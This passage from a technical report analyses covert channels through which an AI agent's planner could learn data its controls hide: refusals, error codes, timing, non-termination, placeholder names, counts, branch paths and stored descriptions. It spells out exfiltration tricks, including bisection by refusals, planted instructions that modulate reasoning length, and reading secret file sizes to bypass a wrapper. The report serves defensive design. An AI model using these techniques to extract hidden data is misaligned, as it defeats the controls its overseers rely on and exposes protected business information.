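Of the 520 skills with confirmed leaks, 83 were malicious. The other 437 leaked through carelessness and had 1,371 issues between them. Of these issues, 1,007 (73.5%) were "information exposure", meaning credentials in console logs, debugging output or API responses. For example, one skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access tokens to the console. The framework put that output into the model's context, where an attacker could get it by asking the model. With the institute's planner, no request would be needed, because the leak is complete once the text is in the planner's context.

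The 73.5% is a share of the issues in careless skills. Only 352 skills, about 2% of the sample, had an issue of this kind. The figure also depends on the search, which began with credential keywords and would have missed a tool that printed a supplier's name. The study shows that data can leak from the console into the model's context and that this route is common among careless leaks, but it does not measure how often business data like the institute's leaks this way.

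Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and counted as careless only because they leaked in the runs with planted instructions. If the institute tested its tools' error output only on ordinary orders, it could miss a similar share of the leaks.

Log files are a slower route because their contents stay out of the conversation until the agent opens them. An agent that can run shell commands may open them while looking for the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues found only five issues in leftover files of this kind, such as shell histories and caches. In one, a skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that any program on the machine could read.

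### What a refusal gives away

A tool returns an error when a call fails, whereas a refusal means that a policy check stopped a call that might otherwise have worked. A refusal can reveal the label on data that the planner has never seen.

Suppose the planner passes the placeholder for the note on approvals to an email tool, with Marco as the recipient, and the application refuses. The refusal reveals that Marco may not read the note. If every note has the same list of readers, the planner may already have this information. But if the institute excludes Marco only from notes about defence work, the refusal also reveals that the order is for defence work. The planner could then try other recipients. With 50 employees, a list of readers can hold up to 50 bits, one for each person, but each successful attempt sends an email, which somebody would probably notice.

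Some policies depend on a value or on past events. APPA, the system with disposable child branches, can check a call against a running total of spending, so a refusal may reveal something about the total. It also logs completed actions, and a policy can require that a certain action has or hasn't already happened.

All branches of an APPA agent share this log, so a child branch can pass information to its parent without using the narrow return channel. Suppose a child reads the hidden record and completes a logged action only if the supplier is Acme. The parent then attempts a call that the policy permits only after that action. The parent can tell whether the supplier is Acme by whether the application refuses the call, even if the child returned nothing. The shared log also has legitimate uses. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' benchmark tasks, a child reads a personnel file and logs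 that the review is complete, which allows the parent to send a notice. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert channels from their guarantees, so the leak doesn't contradict their proofs. The institute would still have to control which actions a child can log.

### Refusals that the planner could have predicted

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; the journal version of a 2005 paper) had already shown that refusals can reveal protected data in statistical databases. The refusals come from an auditor, a program that remembers past questions and refuses a new one if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. Unlike adding noise, this method keeps every released answer exact.

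Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example of Nissim's, adapted here to the institute. The planner asks what three orders cost in total and learns that it was $15,000. It then asks for the highest of the three prices. That price must be at least $5,000, and if it is exactly $5,000, all three orders must have cost the same. If it is higher, the answer would leave open which order cost what. So if the auditor refuses, the planner can conclude that each order cost $5,000.

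A refusal can also reveal secrets when combined with a later answer. In another of the slides' examples, three secret values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within about 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so that sum must be extreme, with both values close to 0 or both close to 100. The auditor then reports that the second and third values add up to 50, which rules out a second value near 100. The first two must therefore be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

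Kenthapadi and colleagues propose simulatable auditing, in which someone who knows only the past questions and answers, and the new question, could predict whether the auditor will refuse. The auditor therefore has to decide without looking at the hidden data. After giving out the $15,000 total, it would always refuse to name the highest price, because the three prices might be equal and the answer would then reveal them all. The planner could have worked out that the auditor would refuse, so it learns nothing from the refusal. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the prices are $3,000, $5,000 and $7,000, even though the answer would have been harmless.

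For yes-or-no facts, an auditor that must rule out every possible disclosure without looking at the data would have to refuse every count, because any count might include every order in the group and so reveal them all. It would refuse even if only four of ten orders needed a second signature. Shmatikov notes that this problem seems to call for an auditor that considers the actual values, but refusals that depend on those values can leak information about them. An institute that wants counts would have to accept some risk of disclosure or add noise. Work on exact answers has continued, and *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for mixed questions about sums, maxima, minima and deviations.

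The same principle works better for the institute's orders. Suppose the planner's earlier results show that a $4,000 order went through and a $6,000 order failed because of the limit, so the limit must be between $4,000 and $5,999. Refusing a $7,000 order or accepting a $3,000 one would then reveal nothing new. Using the limit to decide on a $5,000 order would reveal more, so a simulatable rule would refuse that order without checking the limit. However many orders the planner tried, 2,000 possible whole-dollar limits would remain.

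The institute could apply such a rule from the start by telling the planner that it may place orders of up to $4,000 and refusing anything larger in the same way every time. This would reveal only that the limit is at least $4,000. However, a person would have to approve orders between $4,000 and $5,000, even though the limit allows them. The institute must also hide from the planner which larger orders that person approves, since those decisions depend on the limit too. If the institute lowered the limit below $4,000, it would also have to lower the published figure, which would reveal the change to the planner.

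### Hints after a refusal, or silence

A bare refusal gives the planner no guidance on what to do next. Two 2026 designs, APPA and SPA, address this problem in opposite ways.

APPA responds to a refusal with a list of remedies. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because the agent's context is too untrusted or too confidential, reading more data can't fix it, since labels only get stricter. The application therefore searches the policy for other changes that would let the call through. The agent might complete a required step first, run the call in a child branch, or ask for approval of that exact call. In their example, an agent that wants to refund a customer learns that it needs a manager's approval, gets it and completes the refund. The agent can't reuse the approval for another call.

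For the institute, a remedy can contain the information that the policy hides. For example, "Get a second signature from the head of procurement" may repeat part of the note on approvals. APPA has seven kinds of remedy, so a list that shows only which kinds are available has at most 128 versions and can carry up to 7 bits. A list that names people or documents can carry more. As with refusals, the list leaks nothing if the planner could have derived it from information it already has. The application builds the list from rules that the designers have registered, so they can check in advance what it might disclose, which they can't do with the text of an arbitrary exception.

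To find out how much the remedies help, Kravchenko and colleagues removed them and ran GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, their benchmark of 20 office tasks, five times per task under each of two prompts. The agent completed the task in 35.0% of these 200 runs, while the full system completed 87% under one prompt and 89% under the other. No attack succeeded with or without the remedies.

This comparison measures usefulness, not leakage, because the benchmark's attack checks don't cover what the planner learns. The reduced version still told the agent that the application had blocked a call, so the refusal itself still leaked information. It removed both the hints and the tool for carrying out a remedy, so the drop of more than 50 percentage points doesn't show how much the information in the hints helped. An agent with the tool but vaguer hints might do nearly as well. Kravchenko and colleagues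 also designed the benchmark to exercise their recovery mechanisms, so the drop would probably be smaller on other tasks.

SPA plans each request in one go and gives the planner no feedback. *SPA* explains that feedback would let the planner keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. Without feedback, though, the planner also can't repair a harmless mistake. About 37% of test runs reached execution with flow control on, compared with about 81% without it. About 53% of the runs with flow control ended at the policy check.

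The planner can still learn about the failure later. When the user makes another request, the planner's prompt lists earlier completed requests and describes the results they stored. A plan that the checker rejected stores nothing, so the planner can infer from a missing result that something went wrong. The user can also see the failure and mention it in the next request.

SPA checks a plan against policy before any tool runs. The check uses the plan and labels derived from the designers' policies, without reading the hidden values, so a rejection would be the same whatever the supplier or the limit was. If the labels aren't secret, the institute could therefore explain these rejections fully to the planner and withhold only the failures that occur after tools start reading records. The planner might then revise a plan until it passes, a risk that SPA avoids, but a checker that wrongly accepts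 some plans needs fixing in any case.

### Closing the route, and what it costs

The tool can check the planner's own input before it opens the purchasing record. If the date is invalid or the amount isn't a number, the tool can report the mistake in detail, since the message can't depend on data it hasn't read. If the tool instead checked the price against the limit before it checked the date, an error message about the date would reveal that the price was within the limit.

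For failures after that point, Tallam and Miller recommend replacing exceptions with an explicit result type. Every call then returns the same structure, with one field for whether it succeeded and one for the error, and the program treats both outcomes the same way. They also want both outcomes to take the same time, so that the delay doesn't reveal the result. A uniform structure keeps stray text out, but a planner that reads the success field still receives one bit, whether the call succeeded. The field leaks nothing only if the planner never sees it or could have predicted its value.

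The error field should hold one of a few fixed codes. Designers can base the codes on what the planner should do next, such as "try later", "change the order" and "ask a person", and leave out the cause. Counting success, there are four possible outcomes, so the result reveals at most 2 bits. This bound holds only if the application catches every exception at the boundary, discards the message and any console output, and returns one of the codes even for failures that nobody anticipated. However, vague codes lead to wasted calls, because "change the order" doesn't specify whether to change the price, the date or the material.

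Staff still need to be able to find out what went wrong. The application can save the full error in a file that only they can read and give the planner a random reference number, which must not encode anything about the failure. An agent with shell access must not be able to open that file. Staff must also avoid revealing protected details in their replies, since an engineer who tells the agent to split the order because the limit is $5,000 has released all 16 bits of the limit.

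The strictest remedy is failing closed, where the application ends the whole task at the first fault and tells the planner nothing, as SPA does. This works well for failures that should be rare, such as a missing label or an answer that doesn't fit its schema. It works badly for the approval limit, because orders above the limit are routine in purchasing, and each one would end a planning run that a person then has to restart. If that person restarts it with a smaller order, the planner can infer what happened, so the institute has to count the restart as a use of the channel.

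## Timing, termination and resource use

Tallam and Miller recommend that successes and failures take equal time. This matters only if someone who must not learn the secret can measure the time. A language model receives only text, and it computes nothing between requesting a tool call and reading the result. The planner therefore can't distinguish a lookup that takes a minute from one that takes a second unless the text differs.

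### Clocks in the planner's context

A planner can use many kinds of text as a clock. An application may timestamp every message, and a tool may return a field such as `"elapsed_ms": 412`. A planner with shell access can run `date`. The application may also report how many steps, tokens or dollars the planner has left, and these figures depend on hidden work if they include the quarantined model's usage. Any public number that changes steadily also works. If staff place an order every few seconds, the planner can estimate how long a call took by comparing the latest order numbers before and after it.

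The capacity of the timing channel depends on how many durations the planner can tell apart. Eight distinguishable durations carry at most 3 bits per call, so nine calls could carry all 26 bits of the supplier and the approval limit.

| Text that the planner reads | Possible values | Most it can carry per call |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time in milliseconds, up to 30 seconds | 30,000 | 14.9 bits |
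| Elapsed time in whole seconds, up to 30 | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| Tokens the quarantined model used, 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Number of retries, 0 to 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Whether the call timed out | 2 | 1 bit |

Bits leaked through these channels add to those in the answer. A delay with eight distinguishable values adds three bits to the institute's nine-bit answer, and the resulting 12 bits are enough to identify the supplier in one call.

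Costa and colleagues exclude timing from the guarantees they prove for FIDES, and Kravchenko and colleagues do the same for APPA. FIDES does hide some timing information by accident, because a label on one part of a tool's result also covers every field below it. If a secret record contains a latency field, the application hides that field with the rest of the record. A timestamp that the application adds to the message afterwards isn't part of the result, so the designers have to remove it themselves.

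Removing the planner's access to clocks is usually the easiest remedy. The planner needs today's date to schedule experiments, but the application can supply it once, at the start of the session. If the planner sends ten lookups at once, the application should wait for all of them and return the results in the order of the requests, because the order in which they finish also depends on how long they take. However, a planner without a clock can't time out a slow tool, so the application has to do it.

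A budget needs different treatment, because a planner that can't see its budget may overspend. The running cost resembles the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, and his idea of a published price list works here. The application can charge the planner a fixed price for each query to the quarantined model, whatever the query actually costs. The planner could then calculate its remaining budget from its own queries, so seeing the balance would give it no new information. The institute still needs a separate limit on real spending, and if that limit ends a task, the planner may learn something from being interrupted.

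### Work that depends on hidden data

Durations can vary with the secret even if nobody intends to leak it. If the purchasing tool checks a supplier's past orders one by one, checking a supplier with 200 orders takes longer than checking one with five. A supplier whose server often fails causes more retries.

Tallam and Miller describe a loop that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, which exposes the number to anyone who can count the requests. A planner that sees a step counter could also learn the number. Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining them into one bulk request. With a cap of 16, there are 17 possible counts, which can reveal up to about 4.1 bits, while a single bulk request always counts as one step.

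The quarantined model's response time also varies, because longer answers take longer to write. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that an attacker who knows the token count and the sizes of the input and output can infer the language of a translation, because language models need more tokens for the same amount of text in some languages than in others. Across three translation models and more than 12 languages, the average precision was between 77.2% and 82.5%. The paper also shows that an attacker can infer whether a model classified a text as positive or negative, because the accompanying explanations differ in length. The attacker can use the response time instead of the token count.

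A narrow schema removes most of the variation in the answer's length, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A quarantined model might reason for 100 tokens about one record and 900 about another, and return `true` for both. The schema limits the answer to one bit but doesn't limit the running time or the token bill. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction in the record to reason at length only if the supplier is Acme.

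### Programs that never finish

A program can also reveal a secret through whether it terminates. Many tools for checking information flow guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, which allows this leak. The usual justification is that the leak reveals at most one bit per run. This is true of a program that shows only a final result, since the observer can learn about the secret only from whether the result arrives.

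The justification fails for programs that produce output along the way, as Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show with a short program:

`for i = 0 to max { output i; if (i = secret) { loop forever } }`

If the secret is the institute's approval limit of 5,000, the program prints the numbers from 0 to 5,000 and then prints nothing more. The last number printed reveals all 16 bits of the secret. Three established checkers, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept programs of this kind because the counting loop doesn't depend on the secret, and the branch that does prints nothing and changes nothing.

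Askarov and colleagues also prove that no program with this guarantee can leak much faster. At each step, the program can either print the one value it would print for any secret or go silent. Over *t* outputs, the observer therefore sees one of at most *t* + 1 possible outcomes, which reveals at most log₂(*t* + 1) bits. To reveal an *N*-bit secret with certainty, a program needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs. If all secrets are equally likely, *t* outputs raise the chance of guessing the secret from 1/2ᴺ to at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ.

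In one test on a 3 GHz processor, a 32-bit secret leaked in under 6 seconds. At that rate, a credit card number of about 50 bits would take an estimated 18.5 days to leak, and a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible to extract. The institute's secrets are much shorter than a key. If a tool reports "checked 412 of 1,024 firms" and then stalls on the order's supplier, it has identified the supplier. Reporting progress only in whole percentages would limit the leak to about 6.7 bits.

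The proof covers a single run. A planner that can call a tool repeatedly can learn one bit from whether each call finishes or stalls, so it doesn't have to wait for a long count. If the tool stalls whenever an order exceeds the limit, the planner can find the limit by bisection in sixteen calls.

How strictly to treat these leaks depends on who wrote the program. Bay and Askarov explain in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* that untrusted code calls for the strict guarantee, while the lenient one may be enough for code that won't aggressively exploit termination. The institute can probably be lenient with its own purchasing tool, as long as the planner can't choose inputs that make it stall. It should be strict with a quarantined model that may have read a planted instruction.

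A time limit solves most of the problem. The application stops the tool after, say, 60 seconds and reports a timeout, which adds one outcome to the schema's 512. This works only if the application withholds all progress messages until the call ends. APPA also needs its own time limit, because its proofs show that an agent's permissions eventually stop narrowing but don't guarantee that the agent stops running.

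### Padding and random delay

The company that hosts the planner can time a tool call even if clocks are removed from the text, because its servers send the request and later receive the result. If the institute wants to keep the supplier secret from that company, or if the planner needs a clock for its work, the application has to control the delay.

The strictest method is padding, which makes every call last as long as the slowest one. If every result arrives after exactly 60 seconds, the delay reveals nothing. But padding can make a tool much slower. If most lookups take 2 seconds, a series of 100 normally finishes in under four minutes, but with padding it takes 100 minutes. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) adds that a program with a fixed running time must either truncate its input or reveal an upper limit on how much data it accepts. The purchasing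 tool might have to skip older orders to finish within 60 seconds.

Adding a random delay hurts performance less, but it only slows the leak. Suppose a lookup takes 2 seconds if the supplier is Acme and 3 seconds otherwise, and the application adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. One lookup reveals very little. Over 400 lookups of the same order, the standard deviation of the average is 0.25 seconds, so an observer who knows how the delay is distributed can tell the two cases apart about 98% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation of the delay quadruples the number of lookups needed, but doesn't limit what the observer can eventually learn.

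The same framework describes an earlier proposal to choose the random delay so that the running time is differentially private. This gives a precise guarantee for each run without padding every run to the length of the slowest. But as with noisy counts, the privacy losses add up over repeated runs, so the institute would still have to cap the number of lookups.

### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes releasing results on a predicted schedule and slowing the schedule whenever a prediction fails. The mitigator sits between the program and the observer. It can meet any chosen limit on leakage regardless of how the program works, but with some loss of speed.

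In a simple version, the application predicts that every lookup will take 1 second and holds faster results until then. As long as every result is ready in time, the delays reveal nothing. When a result isn't ready, the application doubles the prediction to 2 seconds, then to 4 if necessary, and never lowers it. If no lookup can take longer than 256 seconds, the prediction can double at most eight times, and the observer learns only at which lookup each doubling happened.

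Over 1,000 lookups, each of the eight doublings can happen at any of 1,000 points or not at all, which gives at most 1,001⁸ patterns, or about 80 bits. Over a million lookups, the limit is about 159 bits. If each lookup could freely take any of eight durations, the timing could carry 3,000 bits over 1,000 lookups and 3 million bits over a million. With predictive mitigation, a thousand times as many lookups only doubles the possible leak. If lookups have no maximum duration, the number of doublings still grows only with the logarithm of the elapsed time.

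One slow tool would make every other tool slow under this scheme. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, therefore let the prediction depend on public information, such as the type of request. Each type has its own schedule until it has missed a set number of predictions, *l*, after which the misses of all types count against it. For *M* requests of *R* types over a time *T*, the leak is at most

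log₂(*M* + 1) × ((*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) bits.

If no request can take longer than some fixed time, that time replaces *T*, and the leak grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a proxy between a browser and real web applications, on a page that needs 49 requests. With requests grouped into two types by host, the page took almost three times as long to load. Grouping them into seven types by host and kind of file added only about 30% to the load time and limited the leak to at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. Giving each of the 49 addresses its own schedule was about as fast as using seven types but allowed a much larger leak. In the later paper *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (2012), Zhang, Askarov and Myers built predictive mitigation into a programming language whose type system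 guarantees a limit on this kind of leak.

A limit of 850 bits is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but it is more than 30 times the combined size of the supplier and the approval limit. An ordinary tool would probably leak far less, because its predictions would mostly fail early on and then settle. But a quarantined model under an attacker's control could time the failures to encode the secret. The institute could limit this leak by starting with a prediction of 128 seconds, which leaves only one possible doubling and at most 10 bits over 1,000 lookups. Every lookup would then take more than two minutes, which is hardly better than padding, and padding is safer for secrets this short.

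### Timing channels measured in model services

Researchers have measured several timing and length channels in commercial language-model services, mostly by observing encrypted network traffic. The services send their answers in small pieces as the model writes them, and encryption hides the text but not the size or timing of the packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used both to detect the topic of a user's prompt. For GPT-4o mini, the detector scored 98.1% on a measure that combines how many relevant prompts it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Sending dummy packets at random intervals lowered the score only to 93.3%, and adding random text or sending tokens in batches helped even less. The comparison used this model because it was highly vulnerable and resisted the defences, so other services may do better.

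Timing revealed less than packet sizes or traffic bursts in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), where a classifier had to identify which model was answering. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The classifier was right 66.5% of the time from timing alone, 87.8% from packet sizes, 94.2% from the pattern of bursts and 95.7% from all 168 features together. A defence that hides only the timing would therefore do little here. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applied traffic analysis to agents and inferred what an agent was doing, which agent it was and what kind of job its user had. For instance, someone who uses an agent for diagnosing diseases is probably a doctor.

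Packet sizes and arrival times don't normally appear in a planner's context. To get them, the planner would need a tool that can capture the quarantined model's traffic, or an application that writes such measurements into the conversation. An agent with a shell on the machine that queries the quarantined model might be able to capture that traffic.

A planner could more easily exploit a shared cache. A model service can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same text, so the first token arrives sooner. The attacker here is another customer who times their own requests. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) simulates delays of 5 milliseconds for cached text and 50 for new text. *Mirage* (2026) describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers another customer's prompt by trying possible continuations and observing whether the cache already holds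 them.

To copy this attack, the institute's planner would have to send text to the service that runs the quarantined model, share its cache and see response times in milliseconds. `query_llm` might meet the first two conditions, and a latency field might meet the third. The planner would also have to guess everything that comes before the supplier's name in the quarantined model's prompt, which is easy if the prompt starts with fixed instructions and the supplier is the record's first field.

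The most direct defence listed in *Mirage* is to give each user a separate cache, which loses the time saved by sharing. This doesn't help if the planner and the quarantined model use the same account, because the service treats them as one user. The institute would need to give them separate accounts and make sure the planner's queries never run on the quarantined model's account.

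## What the planner can see of plans, variables and branches

Separate accounts and padded delays keep measurements away from the planner, but the planner still has to refer to the hidden data to use it. It might pass the supplier's placeholder to another tool, or write a plan that branches on whether an order is within the approval limit. The placeholders, and anything the planner later sees of how the plan ran, can vary with the hidden values.

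| What the planner sees | How it could vary at the institute | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable | the tool names it after one of 1,024 suppliers | 10 bits |
| Names of fields | three fields appear only in some records | 3 bits |
| Number of variables | a search finds 0 to 15 orders | 4 bits |
| Label | each record has one of four lists of readers | 2 bits |
| Description of a stored result | it exists only if the lookup succeeded | 1 bit |
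| Steps that ran | the plan has five optional steps | 5 bits |
| Branch taken | the order is above or below the limit | 1 bit |
| Request to plan again | it comes only if the first plan failed | 1 bit |

### Names, counts and labels

FIDES builds a placeholder such as `#lookup_order-result-0.supplier#` from the tool, the call and the field. These are the same for every supplier, so the placeholder doesn't reveal which one it was. But some tools return tables whose field names are data, such as the price comparison `{"Acme": 4650, "Borealis": 4100}`. If the application hid the two prices and named their variables in the usual way, the planner would see both suppliers' names in the placeholders. The tool should instead return a list of entries with the fixed fields `supplier` and `price`, so that the names are hidden in variables too.

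A field that appears only in some records leaks less, but in the same way. If only defence orders have an `export_licence` field, its placeholder shows that the order is for defence work. Every record should therefore have every field, and the application should hide empty values just as it hides full ones.

The number of placeholders usually shows how many records the tool found. Costa and colleagues also describe a simpler planner that stores each whole tool result in one new variable. This hides the count but would also hide the arrival dates the institute's planner needs.

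Counts reveal the most when the planner chooses what to search for. Suppose it searches for order 417 with the supplier set to Acme. It gets a record full of placeholders if Acme is the supplier, and an empty list otherwise. The planner learns this without using `query_llm`, so a cap on questions to the quarantined model wouldn't count the search. If the search accepts several suppliers at once, the planner can identify the right one by bisection in ten searches. The institute could forbid searches on excluded fields. It could also make the tool always return 20 records, some of them dummies, but then every other tool would have to do nothing with a dummy and still report the usual outcome.

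Labels reveal nothing if everything a tool returns gets the same label. If labels depend on the record, a planner that can read them can find out from them who may see each order, without provoking refusals. The label on a computed value can also leak information. If the program reads an extra file only for some suppliers, the joined label may show that it did. *SPA* avoids both problems by withholding labels from the planner and computing them before the plan runs. Its checker examines both sides of every branch and gives them the same starting label, so the labels can't depend on which side runs.

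### Counting the paths through a plan

Suppose the planner writes a plan with three branches. The plan requests a second signature if the order exceeds the approval limit, files a customs form if the supplier is abroad, and opens an account if the supplier is new. The conditions are independent, so the plan has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. Seeing which steps ran gives the planner at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. If every path finishes and the planner sees only that the plan finished, it gets no information.

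Partial information about the path can reveal all of it. Suppose the planner sees only how many extra steps ran. If each of the three branches adds one step, the count is between 0 and 3 and carries at most 2 bits. But if the signature adds one step, the customs form two and the new account four, each count from 0 to 7 matches exactly one path, so the planner gets all 3 bits. A branch's side effects can also reveal that it ran. If the plan adds a meeting to a shared calendar only when an order needs a second signature, a planner that can read the calendar learns whether that branch ran.

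Nesting reduces the number of paths. If the plan checks the second condition only when the first is false, and the third only when both are false, there are four paths instead of eight. In general, a plan with *b* two-way branches and no loops has between *b* + 1 and 2ᵇ paths. A designer can count the paths before the plan runs, and the count holds even if an attacker controls the hidden data. This count covers only the path, so any answers the planner reads along the way add to it.

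A two-way branch inside a loop doubles the number of paths with each repetition. The planner could write a loop that goes through the sixteen binary digits of the approval limit, queries the quarantined model for each digit, and takes one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0. The loop has 65,536 paths, one for each possible limit. If nothing caps the number of repetitions, the path can carry any amount of information. In SPA's planning language, a loop visits each item in a collection once, so it ends if the collection is finite. But a hidden collection can be any length, so the designers would still have to set a maximum number of repetitions.

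### How much comes back to the planner

Designs differ mainly in how much of the run the planner gets to see.

| Design | What returns while a task runs | What the planner sees at the next request |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | the outcome of every call, with hidden values as placeholders | the conversation so far |
| TACIT | the output of each program, with secrets redacted | the conversation so far, with secrets still redacted |
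| SPA | nothing | earlier requests and descriptions of stored results |

In FIDES, the planner chooses each branch itself after reading the last outcome, so path counting adds little. Leakage depends mainly on how much each outcome reveals and how many calls the planner can make.

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT around typed Scala programs. Its agent also works in a loop and reads the output of each program. A secret text has the type `Classified[String]`. A program can apply a pure function (one without side effects) to it with `map`, and the result stays wrapped. For example, a program can test inside `map` whether the approval limit is at least $5,000, but it gets back only a wrapped true or false. An ordinary `if` outside the wrapper can't use that value, so the agent can't make a visible action depend on it. This closes the implicit flows that FIDES leaves open, except those through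 timing and termination, which Odersky and colleagues exclude.

If the program prints a secret, the agent reads `Classified(****)` while the user's terminal shows the real text. In one example, the agent has a trusted model summarise a secret contract, then calculates the summary's length in the next turn. The user sees the summary and its length, but the agent sees neither. The agent does see compiler errors, which can be as detailed as necessary because the compiler hasn't read the secret data.

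The wrapper hides the number of items in a list only if it encloses the whole list. In TACIT's version of the AgentDojo tasks, `getUnreadEmails` returns one wrapped list, so the agent doesn't learn how many emails there are. The file functions hide less. In the published interface, a file's name, its size and whether it exists are ordinary values, even for secret files, so a file named after the supplier would reveal who the supplier is.

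A secret file's size could leak even more. The agent could apply a pure function that turns the approval limit into a text of that many letters, save the wrapped text in a secret file and then read the file's size. A limit of $5,000 gives a file of 5,000 bytes, which reveals all 16 bits. This gets around the wrapper completely unless the implementation refuses to report the size of secret files or wraps the size as well.

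Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, some with planted instructions and some in which the user asked for the secrets. With the wrapper, no secret text appeared in the agent's output. Without it, secrets appeared in 1.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% with MiniMax M2.5. The agents also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper (99.2% and 90.0%) than without it (83.3% and 88.3%). But the test checked the output for secret content, so it wasn't designed to catch a secret encoded as a file size or a count.

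### SPA's stored descriptions

SPA returns the least information to the planner. The planner writes a plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop. An interpreter then runs the plan exactly as written. After a successful run, it stores each result's value, label and description for use in later requests, but later planners see only the description.

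Suppose a user asks for the record of order 417 on Monday, and on Tuesday asks the agent to send the supplier a reminder. Tuesday's planner is told that a purchasing record for order 417 is in storage and which fields it has. It writes a plan that retrieves the record and passes the supplier's address to the email tool, without seeing the record itself or the address.

The description consists of a schema, the purpose of the step, the meaning of the result and a link to the request that produced it. The planner wrote the purpose and the meaning on Monday, before any tool ran, so neither can depend on what the tool found. The schema also predates the run. It can show that a result is a list of orders, but not how many orders there are. The description's text is therefore the same whoever the supplier is.

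SPA stores nothing if a run fails, so whether a description exists at all can still depend on hidden data. A planner could exploit this by writing a plan that asks the quarantined model to return an object if the approval limit is at least $32,768 and an empty value otherwise, and then uses a field of that object. According to SPA's instructions to the planner, using a field of an empty value makes the run fail. At the next request, the planner would see whether the results are in storage and learn one bit. The leak is slow, because finding the limit would take sixteen such requests, and the user would notice the failures. The institute could close it by storing a description of every accepted plan's results, even if the run fails, but later plans would then sometimes try to retrieve a result that doesn't exist.

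Branches could leak faster. *SPA* says the system stores each value that a tool or the quarantined model produces. If this includes values produced inside a branch, the list of descriptions would reveal which path the plan took. For example, a stored "confirmation of the second signature" would show that the order exceeded the limit. Read literally, the paper's pseudocode for storing results skips these values because it doesn't go into branches, unlike its pseudocode for checking and running plans. An implementer who added them to make more results reusable would open this channel.

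The user's requests are harder to control. SPA treats them as trusted, but a user who has read Monday's results might write on Tuesday, "Why is Acme late?" The planner then reads the supplier's name directly, and later planners in the session see it in the list of earlier requests. To prevent this, the institute would have to check staff messages before they reach the planner, or ask staff to refer to orders by number.

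### The cost of hiding the results

SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because of integrity checks. The planner saw no tool results with or without the checks, so the fall doesn't measure how hiding results affects completion. The drop was 35 percentage points for travel tasks, 28.6 for Slack, 25 for office work and about 6 for banking. SPA gives each variable a single label and has no way to approve an untrusted value after checking it, so it also rejects many harmless plans.

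An institute that cares only about what the planner learns could switch off the integrity checks and keep the results hidden, but it would lose some protection against planted data. Without the checks, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all in one banking task.

A second benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ, gives a better idea of how hiding values from the planner affects task completion. It splits each AgentDojo task into two to five requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. With flow checks off, SPA completed 62.5% of these tasks when the planner saw only descriptions of earlier results and 65.9% when it saw the values. Seeing the values raised completion from 56% to 81% in banking but lowered it from 70% to 50% in travel, which has only 20 tasks. When a needed result was in storage, the planner that saw only descriptions retrieved it 95.4% of the time.

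So descriptions seem to be enough for most reuse. But even the planner that saw stored values had to plan each request before any of that request's tools ran, and the comparison doesn't show how much this reduces performance. All the tests used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger planner might do better.

### Why computer-use plans need more branches

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with a planner that never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each case. When the plan runs, a vision model describes the screen, and another model query checks the description against a prediction, for example that a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the true-or-false answer to choose the next branch. Foerster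 and colleagues call this method NOVA and compared its plans with plans for AgentDojo's typed tools.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in the computer-use plans are fallbacks that aren't used in a given run. On a set of 60 tasks, the extra branches raised the share the agent solved within three attempts from 18.3% with the basic prompt to 58.3% with NOVA.

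They also make the path much more informative. With four two-way branches and no loops, a plan has 5 to 16 paths, which can carry at most 4 bits. With 40 branches, it has at least 41 paths and could have 2⁴⁰, enough for 40 bits, which is more than the supplier and the approval limit combined. An honest run would probably reveal far less than that about an order, because many of the branches check harmless things, such as whether a browser is open. Still, a typed purchasing tool would give the institute far fewer paths to worry about than an agent that clicks through a purchasing website.

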